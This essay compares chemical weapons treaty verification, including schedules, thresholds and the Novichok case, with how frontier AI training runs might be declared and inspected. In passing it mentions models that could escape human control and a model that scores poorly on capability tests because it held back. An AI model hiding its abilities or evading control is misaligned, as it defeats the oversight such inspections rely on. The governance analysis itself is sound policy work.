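# Lessons from chemical weapons verification for inspecting frontier AI training

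## What the chemical weapons treaty inspects, and what a training run is

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and sets up an inspectorate to check that its members comply. It is the only treaty that outlaws a whole class of weapons and also sends international inspectors into ordinary private industry. These industry inspections interest people who work on AI governance because private companies train the most capable AI models, mostly for commercial ends. Many researchers fear that such models could help attackers, unsettle relations between states or escape human control. If states ever agree to limit or monitor that training, someone will have to check that they comply. The chemical weapons inspectors have almost thirty years of experience inspecting an industry that no government wants to close.

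### The bargain

Before the Convention, the main rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states own them. Many governments signed with reservations that reduced the Protocol to little more than a promise not to use these weapons first (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Trapp, a chemist, advised the Convention's negotiators and then worked for thirteen years in the organisation that runs it. The Convention bans development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Each member, or state party, must destroy its chemical weapons and the plants that made them by fixed dates, with international inspectors watching.

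Governments could not treat chemistry itself this way, because makers of drugs, plastics, dyes and pesticides all depend on toxic chemicals, some of which are one reaction away from a weapon. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, is also the raw material for mustard gas. So the negotiators allowed civilian chemistry under conditions. Each state collects figures from the companies that make, process or consume chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and sends them to The Hague as a declaration. Inspectors then visit the sites. Trade rules also give states a reason to join, because members may transfer chemicals on the two stricter lists only to one another, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

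The Convention places duties on states, which pass them on to firms. Every member must make it a crime at home for anyone to do what the Convention forbids governments to do, so that national courts can prosecute a company or a lone chemist. An international inspector can enter a factory in Ohio because the United States agreed to such visits and then passed a law to enforce that agreement at factories.

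The treaty's organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has three main organs. The Conference of the States Parties includes all members and meets every year. It is ultimately responsible for compliance and can suspend some of a member's rights if that member stays in breach. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, handles compliance from day to day. It decides matters of substance by two thirds of its full membership, or 28 votes, so no single state has a veto. The Technical Secretariat is the professional staff, including the inspectors.

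The Secretariat establishes the facts and the Council judges what they mean. Trapp notes that the treaty text is rather vague about who finally decides whether a state has broken the rules. Some negotiators wanted each government to decide for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would also have to choose who decides, because a technical finding about a data centre would not by itself settle whether a government had cheated.

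The Secretariat does three kinds of work on site. In a routine inspection, its staff visit a declared facility to check that the declaration is accurate and complete. The OPCW describes these visits as cooperative events without an investigative approach. In a challenge inspection, staff respond to another member's suspicion of a violation. They can go at very short notice to any place in a member's territory, declared or not, and the host may not refuse. In an investigation of alleged use, they collect samples, medical evidence and testimony after a reported attack with a toxic chemical.

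The Convention has 193 states parties, including the United States and China. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and observers widely suspect some of the four of holding stockpiles or advanced capabilities, according to *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons*, a chapter of an online course on disarmament. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline of 2012. The total excludes undeclared weapons, such as those Syria kept back.

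Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, industry verification makes up a growing share of the OPCW's work, and *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons* argues for a Secretariat with more industry inspectors and fewer weapons experts. Industry verification is also the part of the regime that most resembles what a government might want for AI.

### How a model comes into being

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first stage of a training run, the program takes a passage of text, predicts the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words, and often over images and computer code too. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal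 of reasoning because they all improve its predictions.

The arithmetic is simple, and there is an enormous amount of it. Take Nvidia's H200, a specialised AI chip that is no longer the company's best. It can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40% of that rate. A developer who runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, gets:

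100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

One such chip would need about 25,000 years to do the same work. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together the chips draw up to 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 60,000 American homes, not counting cooling and other equipment. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months over the past decade.

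The chips must also share their results at every step, so developers house them in one building, or a few linked ones, and connect them with a dedicated high-speed network.

Pre-training yields a model that continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training turns it into a usable product. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing software, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing in this stage goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries, and developers can spread it over more sites than pre-training. Post-training is therefore harder to inspect than pre-training, which has a clear start and end and is large enough to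 notice. It can go on in rounds for months, and anyone who holds the weights can begin another round with far less equipment than pre-training requires.

Hardware fails often in a cluster of this size, so the training software saves the model's state at regular intervals. After a failure, the run resumes from the latest of these saved copies, called checkpoints. The weights at the end of post-training are the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second line in under half an hour.

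### What a run leaves behind

Some of the traces are physical. The developer has to buy chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. It also has to build or rent a building, connect it to the grid and cool it. Satellites can see the building and its cooling plant, and utilities know how much power it draws. The chips in a large run work and pause in step, so the site's power draw can swing by many megawatts within seconds, which serving customers does not usually cause. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases much of its case for verification on facts like these. It argues that compute is necessary for frontier AI, detectable, measurable and concentrated in few hands, and that it cannot be copied as data and algorithms can.

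Physical traces show where a large computation took place and roughly how big it was, but they reveal much less about its purpose. The same brief discusses meters that engineers could fit to existing chips to record energy use and communication patterns, but acknowledges that these meters could not verify what was being computed.

To verify the content of a training run, an inspector would need the scheduler's log of which chips ran which job, the training code, the data, the record of the model's falling error, and the checkpoints. These records could support quite strong tests. For example, given two successive checkpoints and the code and data that the developer says it used between them, an inspector could rerun that stretch of training and check whether it produces the second checkpoint, apart from small rounding differences. But the records are stored on the developer's own machines,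 where its staff can alter or delete them, and they contain its most valuable secrets.

The finished weights are in one important respect the least informative trace, because nobody can yet determine from them everything a model is able or inclined to do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to another party. It thinks a verifier could check other claims now or soon, most of them about the run and the site rather than the model: how much compute a developer has, how much of it goes to training, where it is, where the training data came from and whether the developer carried out the safety tests it promised.

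### A substance and a file

Private firms do most of the work in both chemistry and AI. Both industries are also dual-use, meaning that the same plant or product can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and its purpose isn't evident from the plant or product alone. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but has also killed people in Syria, and a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender patch them or a thief exploit them.

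The similarity between chemical weapons and AI training weakens when inspectors look for evidence. An inspector can take a sample of a chemical, and a laboratory can identify it without relying on the plant manager's account. Some breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin can also persist in soil for years. Stockpiles take up space, and burning the agent in a furnace destroys it permanently.

Because a model is information, an inspector can watch an engineer delete a set of weights and still not know whether another copy exists. A partial substitute for the chemist's sample is a hash, a short code computed from a file that identifies it. With a hash, an inspector could confirm that the model on a server is the one the developer declared, without taking the weights away. This would not help much against a developer who cheats, since a trivial change to a single weight produces a different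 code.

The disarmament part of the chemical weapons treaty therefore has no good counterpart in AI. The OPCW could certify in 2023 that the last declared tonne had been destroyed, but no one could certify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. The part that deals with industry looks more promising, and AI is easier to inspect in one respect. The OPCW warns that people can make chemical weapons on a small scale in purpose-built laboratories or even at home, whereas nobody can pre-train a frontier model at home. This advantage lasts only as long as the training run, because the finished file can leave the building in half an hour. Chemical inspectors can often still find evidence if they arrive late, but inspectors of AI training would do best to be present, or to have instruments in place, while the chips are running.

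### The position in December 2026

No treaty provides for inspecting AI training. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by American companies, and the technical means for checks between rival states are in dispute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification devices built into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

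The United States and China, which lead in the technology, have agreed only to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An earlier round took place in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. By 24 September they had held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counted as their first AI dialogue. After President Trump received President Xi in Washington that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

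*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official wordings, which differ slightly. Washington promised the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing "in" November. The Chinese version also keeps the term AI, although the White House had announced that both sides would now call it "super intelligence". Neither version mentions declarations or inspections. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify a call on the new channel.

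On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the nearest thing so far to a shared technical basis for inspection, but the two presidents announced nothing so specific when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account had one line on AI, about improving communication and keeping the technology under human control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had hoped for more. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).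 An inspector of training runs could do little to check such a pledge, because it concerns how AI is used in war.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that the H200, the chip used in the calculation above, remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. The controls require Washington to learn where chips go and who rents them, which an inspectorate would also need to know. But Beijing has little reason to help, because the controls are meant to help the US compete with China.

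Thorbecke expects more from companies' self-interest than from any accord between governments, and she cites recent, mostly Chinese evidence. Only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, however, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of the most serious risks, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to test whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Reports like these would give an inspector claims to check but no right to check them, and a company that dislikes the findings can stop publishing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

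## Deciding what to control: lists, thresholds and a rule about purpose

No inspectorate could visit every chemical plant or data centre in the world, so the drafters of an inspection treaty have to decide which ones to cover. The Convention's negotiators did this with three lists of chemicals and a set of quantity thresholds. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone intends for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine only which chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check.

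### Three lists and a catch-all

The schedules rank chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much legitimate industry depends on them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* makes a chemical a candidate for Schedule 1 if it has little or no peaceful use and a state has developed or used it as a weapon, as with the nerve agent sarin. Close chemical relatives of a listed agent are also candidates, as are the ingredients for the last step in making one. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, the raw material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make polyurethane foam.

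A fourth class has no list at all. It takes in any sizeable plant that makes organic (carbon-based) chemicals absent from the schedules.

| Class | Example | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (100 kg or 1 kg for the most toxic entries) | Ten times the declaration threshold |
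| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | A pesticide plant | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The duties are heaviest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* requires most production to take place at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of at most 100 litres. The state must describe a new facility to the treaty organisation in The Hague 180 days before it opens, and both governments must announce any transfer between states 30 days ahead. Inspectors visit these facilities and may install monitoring instruments.

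Companies that make, process or consume a Schedule 2 chemical must declare last year's quantities, next year's plans and the purpose. If they add an activity after filing those plans, they must declare it at least five days before it starts, according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, a copy of the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Schedule 3 requires much less of a site. Only producers must declare, and they report output in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*. A factory that buys phosgene and turns it into foam does not have to declare its site.

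Plants in the catch-all class come under the rules because of their equipment. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms awaiting inspectors, explains that these plants are versatile, so one that makes a harmless product this year might be able to make a precursor next year. The limit is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because these elements are found in chemical weapons such as sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and mustard gas (sulphur). The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires only a brief declaration, which gives the owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and output range, but does not name the chemicals. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

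This class now accounts for most declarations in Britain. In 2025, 66 organisations filed declarations for it, compared with nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain also collects figures on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals from 253 organisations below the thresholds and reports the figures to The Hague as national totals.

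### The rule behind the lists

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All such chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The Convention permits four purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It makes prohibition the default, so a government needs a legitimate reason to hold a toxic chemical.

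Chlorine is not on any schedule. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, puts world output at more than 55 million tonnes a year and argues that such volumes make inspection impossible. It adds that none of the negotiators expected anyone to use chlorine as a weapon again. A cylinder of chlorine dropped on a town is still a chemical weapon, because the rule about purpose also covers unlisted chemicals. The same rule covered the Novichok nerve agents before states added them to Schedule 1.

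Intentions are hard to inspect, and the negotiators partly solved this by also requiring that the types and quantities of a chemical fit the stated purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency, and it gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory that studies antidotes can justify a few grams of sarin but not a hundred kilograms. The test works best for chemicals with few uses. It is less useful for chlorine at a waterworks, where almost any amount is consistent with treating water.

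The criterion therefore covers far more chemicals than inspectors check. For chemicals outside the declared classes, the OPCW relies on states, which have a duty to ensure that people within their borders use them only for permitted purposes. States do this through criminal law, export controls and security rules. Governments also disagree about how much weight to give the criterion. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the schedules instead, and this has shaped its position on chlorine.

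### Compute thresholds in law

AI law has borrowed the quantity threshold, but measures training compute instead of tonnes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

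The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products. But the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

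California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. No California law requires an outside audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification. A US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

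These laws require declarations, as the chemical weapons system does, but not routine inspections. In November 2026, civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained about this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

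An earlier American rule came closer to the chemical schedules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, much as the Convention sets lower limits for its more toxic entries. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, whatever they used it for, as in the Convention's catch-all class. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

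### What a threshold means in chips

An inspector cannot see operations, but can count chips and days. Take the H200 at its useful rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second. For a run at California's threshold:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Nvidia's B300, a newer chip in wide use in 2026, has a peak rate of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 in the same number format. If it too achieves 40% of its peak, it delivers 10^15 useful operations a second, and the sum becomes:

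10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 1.2 million chip-days

With B300s, about 11,600 chips are enough for a 100-day run. Power demand falls less, from about 20 megawatts to 16, because each B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H200. If the developer trains in a coarser, eight-bit number format, each chip can work about twice as fast, so the run needs half as many. A run at the EU's threshold needs a tenth of the chips and power. That is about 1,200 B300s, which would be hard to pick out in a large commercial data centre.

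A site with 100,000 B300s could cross the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days. A yearly declaration of past activity, which suits a chemical plant, would reach inspectors long after the model was finished. The five-day rule for unplanned Schedule 2 work is a better precedent because it requires notice before the work begins.

A chip count gives a ceiling on what a site could have trained, but the legal threshold applies to a single model, and the same chips may have trained ten small models or answered customers' questions all year. Chemical thresholds apply to individual sites, so a firm that makes 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at each of two sites does not have to declare either. Splitting a training run between two buildings gives an AI developer no such exemption, but an inspector would need the developer's records to add up the parts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification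 methods for international AI agreements*, note that an outsider could estimate a facility's operations from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

### A schedule for training runs

A treaty could sort training runs by their compute, by what the finished model can do, or by what it is for.

Compute is the only one of these measures that a developer knows fairly precisely before the run starts, and it leaves physical traces. But it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms or data. A small model trained on a large model's answers can gain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a threshold could miss it unless the rules also count the compute used to train the larger model. Training compute also doesn't reflect how much better a model may perform when its user lets it work longer on each problem.

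Capability is closest to the danger. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that requires training to stop once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. But testers can measure a skill only after the model has acquired it. A good score proves that the model has the skill, but a model that has it may still score poorly because the testers used the wrong prompts or tools, or because it held back.

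The general purpose criterion is about use, and some uses need separate rules. Baker's other example is a requirement that models for autonomous weapons go through particular safety training. An inspector at the training site can read the declared purpose and compare it with the training data, but cannot see what customers will do with the model a year later.

A workable schedule would probably have to combine all three:

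| Tier | What brings a run or site into it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests show an ability on an agreed list, such as substantial help with making a nerve agent | Training and storage only at approved sites, with instruments running throughout |
| 2 | More than 10^26 operations, or a lower figure for hazardous data such as virus genomes | Declaration of purpose and plans before the run; inspection and tests during it |
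| 3 | More than 10^25 operations | Declaration of compute and purpose; inspection of a random sample |
| Catch-all | A data centre that could carry out a 10^26 run in 100 days, whatever its present use | Declaration of location, chips and main activity |

The catch-all row matters because a developer can switch a data centre from serving customers to training without moving any chips. Wasil and colleagues similarly treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations.

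Tier 1 differs most from its chemical counterpart. A chemist knows before mixing anything whether the product will be sarin, but a developer starting a large training run may not know which particular skills will appear, even though they can forecast general performance fairly well. Runs would therefore have to begin in Tier 2 and move to Tier 1 if tests on the checkpoints showed a listed ability. Someone might have copied the weights by then, so Tier 1 security rules would have to apply to every Tier 2 run that might plausibly reach Tier 1.

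### The sarin objection

Critics of the analogy can point out that sarin has almost no civilian use, so finding it in a factory is close to proof of a violation. A computing cluster, by contrast, can train a model that reads X-rays one month and one that plans cyberattacks the next, so finding the cluster, or even the training run, does not prove a violation.

Chemical inspectors often deal with ambiguous equipment, and it has not stopped them from working. Most British declarations concern plants that could make many things, just as a computing cluster can run many kinds of work. Even the chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's most restricted list, have legitimate uses. In 2025 the British government licensed 11 organisations to work with them for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. The treaty also relaxes its 30-day notice requirement for medical shipments of up to five milligrams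 of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnosis.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the product. At a catch-all plant, inspectors look above all for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, and they can distinguish a nerve agent from a pesticide by testing a sample. With AI, the same model file may help both a doctor and a poisoner. A general-purpose model is therefore more like chlorine than sarin, because whether it does good or harm depends on who has it.

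Inspectors under the Convention do not check chlorine, partly because it has both peaceful and military uses but mainly because the volume is too large. Frontier training runs are also ambiguous, but they are few, expensive and concentrated in a handful of companies, so inspectors could look at every one. They could not determine whether a model was a weapon, but they could check what the developer had declared about its compute, data and safety tests. An AI treaty would therefore need to define breaches in terms of what inspectors can check.

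### A purpose rule for models without a fixed purpose

A purpose rule can apply to a model even if nobody has settled its uses when training ends. The Convention has faced the same problem with chlorine from the start. Its rule covers development, production, possession, transfer and use, so a cylinder that was lawful at the waterworks becomes a weapon when someone diverts it to an attack. An AI treaty could similarly ban building, keeping, supplying or using a model of any size for listed purposes. Such a ban would not need updating when a new kind of model appeared.

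The consistency test would give inspectors of training little to do, though, because "general assistance" is a truthful purpose for most large models and is consistent with almost any data set. The test works better when a developer has declared a narrow purpose. If the developer declares a model for reading medical scans, and the records contain thousands of reinforcement learning tasks that reward breaking into computer networks, the inspector has found a mismatch that needs explaining. Even then, the developer may answer that the tasks were for defence, which corresponds to the Convention's exemption for protection.

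A purpose rule also does not prevent harm that no one intends. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, even though making pesticides is a permitted purpose. Much of the worry about frontier AI is that a developer with good intentions will train a system it cannot control. To address that risk, a treaty needs duties of care, such as testing and secure storage, that apply whatever the developer's purpose. It also needs a way to determine who owes those duties before a training run begins.

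Compute can serve as a threshold as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger, which chemical thresholds don't measure either. The OPCW notes that a few milligrams of the nerve agent VX can kill. Yet a medical laboratory may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, enough to kill thousands of people, without declaring it to the OPCW. Negotiators accepted this because declarations from every small laboratory would have overwhelmed the system, and because the general purpose criterion still applied below the threshold. Baker suggests using compute in a similar way, as one possible sign that a training run needs advance approval from an independent auditor. Wasil and colleagues concede that no single metric is perfect, but they consider the number of operations a relatively straightforward basis for limits.

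Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for such a trigger than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model is not inspected at all, while an unnecessary inspection only takes some of the developer's time and money. The dangerous models it is most likely to miss are specialised biology models and small models trained on the output of large ones. Lower thresholds for hazardous data would catch some of these, as would a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold. California's law has no such power, so it does not apply to a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous that model turns out to be.

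## Keeping the list up to date: the Novichok case

The Convention's negotiators expected chemists to keep inventing poisons, so they made the schedules easier to change than the rest of the treaty. The first amendment to the schedules, which added the Novichok nerve agents, took effect in June 2020, more than twenty years after the Convention did. Newspapers had reported on these agents since the early 1990s, and by 2020 one had been used in an English city.

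### A secret programme and a whistleblower

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed from the 1970s under a programme called Foliant. McLeish reports in *The Skripal case* that American defence officials later speculated that the designers wanted agents that could evade Western detectors and be hidden within a state's commercial industry. If the officials were right, Soviet chemists were working around the Convention before diplomats had finished negotiating it.

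Most of what outsiders know comes from Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the Soviet programme. He published a newspaper article in October 1991, and more disclosures followed in 1992. Russian authorities prosecuted him for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. He moved to the United States and later published a memoir with more technical detail.

When the Convention opened for signature in 1993, its schedules did not list the Novichok agents. Western governments knew about the programme, and *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) gives two reasons for their silence. Raising it in the negotiations might have exposed their intelligence sources, and publicity might have helped other countries make the agents.

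Their silence led to a shortage of evidence. When the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (separate from the UN body of the same name) considered the agents in 2011, it had no information that could confirm the rumours. Kelle (2022), an OPCW policy officer from 2013 to 2019, explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that published accounts disagreed about what the molecules were and offered no verifiable data on their toxicity.

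### Salisbury

In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, almost 40,000 tonnes. The announcement was accurate, but it covered only what Russia had declared. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Scientists at Britain's defence laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and on 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. Britain also told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had for years failed to declare weapons development programmes dating from the 1970s.

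On 16 March Britain formally asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The Convention allows the Secretariat to give members expert help, including evaluating chemicals that are not on the schedules. Because the host invites the inspectors, no member has to accuse another or win a vote. An advance team arrived three days after the request. The full team took blood from the three patients and samples from contaminated places in Salisbury. Two laboratories tested for exposure in the patients and two others tested the environmental samples, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*.

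In its public summary of 12 April, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was very pure. The summary did not name the chemical or call it a Novichok, but governments received a fuller, classified report. The summary also did not address who had made the chemical. Britain had asked what the poison was, and a sample from an English street could not show which laboratory it came from.

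On 30 June Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury. They had found a discarded perfume bottle, and Sturgess had sprayed its contents on her wrists. She died on 8 July. The OPCW found the same chemical in the bottle, at a concentration of 97 to 98%. British prosecutors charged two Russian men, whom May described as military intelligence officers.

Russia denied any part in the attack. Its ambassador to the UN said it had "never developed, produced or stockpiled" such agents, and a Russian defence ministry expert told the Executive Council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make them. A foreign ministry spokeswoman called the OPCW's findings part of a "crude provocation" by British special services, according to the Arms Control Association. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating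 drug once in the American arsenal. The OPCW's Director-General replied that his staff had put a chemical related to BZ into a control sample to test the laboratories' work, and that the chemical had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples.

### How states changed the schedules

An ordinary amendment to the Convention fails if a single member votes against it. Article XV provides an easier route for technical changes, including changes to the schedules:

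1. A member state proposes the change. The Secretariat cannot do so.
2. The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend approval or rejection.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any member objects, the next Conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the official notification.

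The process takes about a year if no one objects. In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of using it, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft an amendment, but neither filed a formal proposal. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States filed one in October. In January 2019 the Council recommended their text by consensus, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision.

Russia had meanwhile proposed five additions. The Council rejected the package, largely because the Secretariat had found that one group of chemicals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia objected to the Council's approval of the Western proposal and Burundi objected to its rejection of the Russian one, so both went to the Conference. Russia then dropped the disputed group, and the Conference approved the two proposals on 27 November 2019, in separate decisions recorded in the OPCW's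 *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020).

The Western proposal described two broad families of chemicals, which by Kelle's estimate contain at least 300 billion possible molecules. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Broad entries make it harder for a chemist to evade the rules by slightly altering a molecule, but Russia complained that the Western entries would include substances of fairly low toxicity.

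The amendment took effect on 7 June 2020 according to Costanzi and Koblentz, though Kelle gives 20 June. Using the earlier date, the delay depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Time until the listing took effect |
|---|---|
| Mirzayanov's first article, October 1991 | 28 years 8 months |
| Convention enters into force, April 1997 | 23 years 1 month |
| Advisory board's review, 2011 | about 9 years |
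| Salisbury poisoning, March 2018 | 2 years 3 months |
| First formal proposal, October 2018 | under 20 months |

The procedure was slow, but it took less than two of the 28 years. For the rest of that time, no state proposed anything.

On 20 August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow. He was flown to Berlin for treatment, and Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the amendment left gaps, partly because one new entry covered a single agent rather than its whole family. Moscow again denied responsibility (Masterson 2021, *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*).

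### What a longer list would not have fixed

The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals did not include Novichok agents when one killed Dawn Sturgess in 2018, but listing them would probably not have saved her. Nobody had declared the agents, and the quantity was far too small for industrial inspectors to notice.

The Convention already required members to declare all their chemical weapons, listed or not, and any site used mainly to develop them since 1946. Trapp notes that governments interpreted the rule on development sites differently and had still not agreed on its meaning in 2019. If Russia was hiding a weapons programme from a treaty that banned it outright, listing the agents would probably not have led it to declare them. The amendment also came too late to uncover some evidence, because the new listing did not require members to declare sites they had already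 dismantled. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated.

A perfume bottle holds a few millilitres, far less than the tonnes handled at the plants industrial inspectors visit. Listing an agent does not bring small research laboratories under these inspections, because they stay below the 100-gram declaration threshold.

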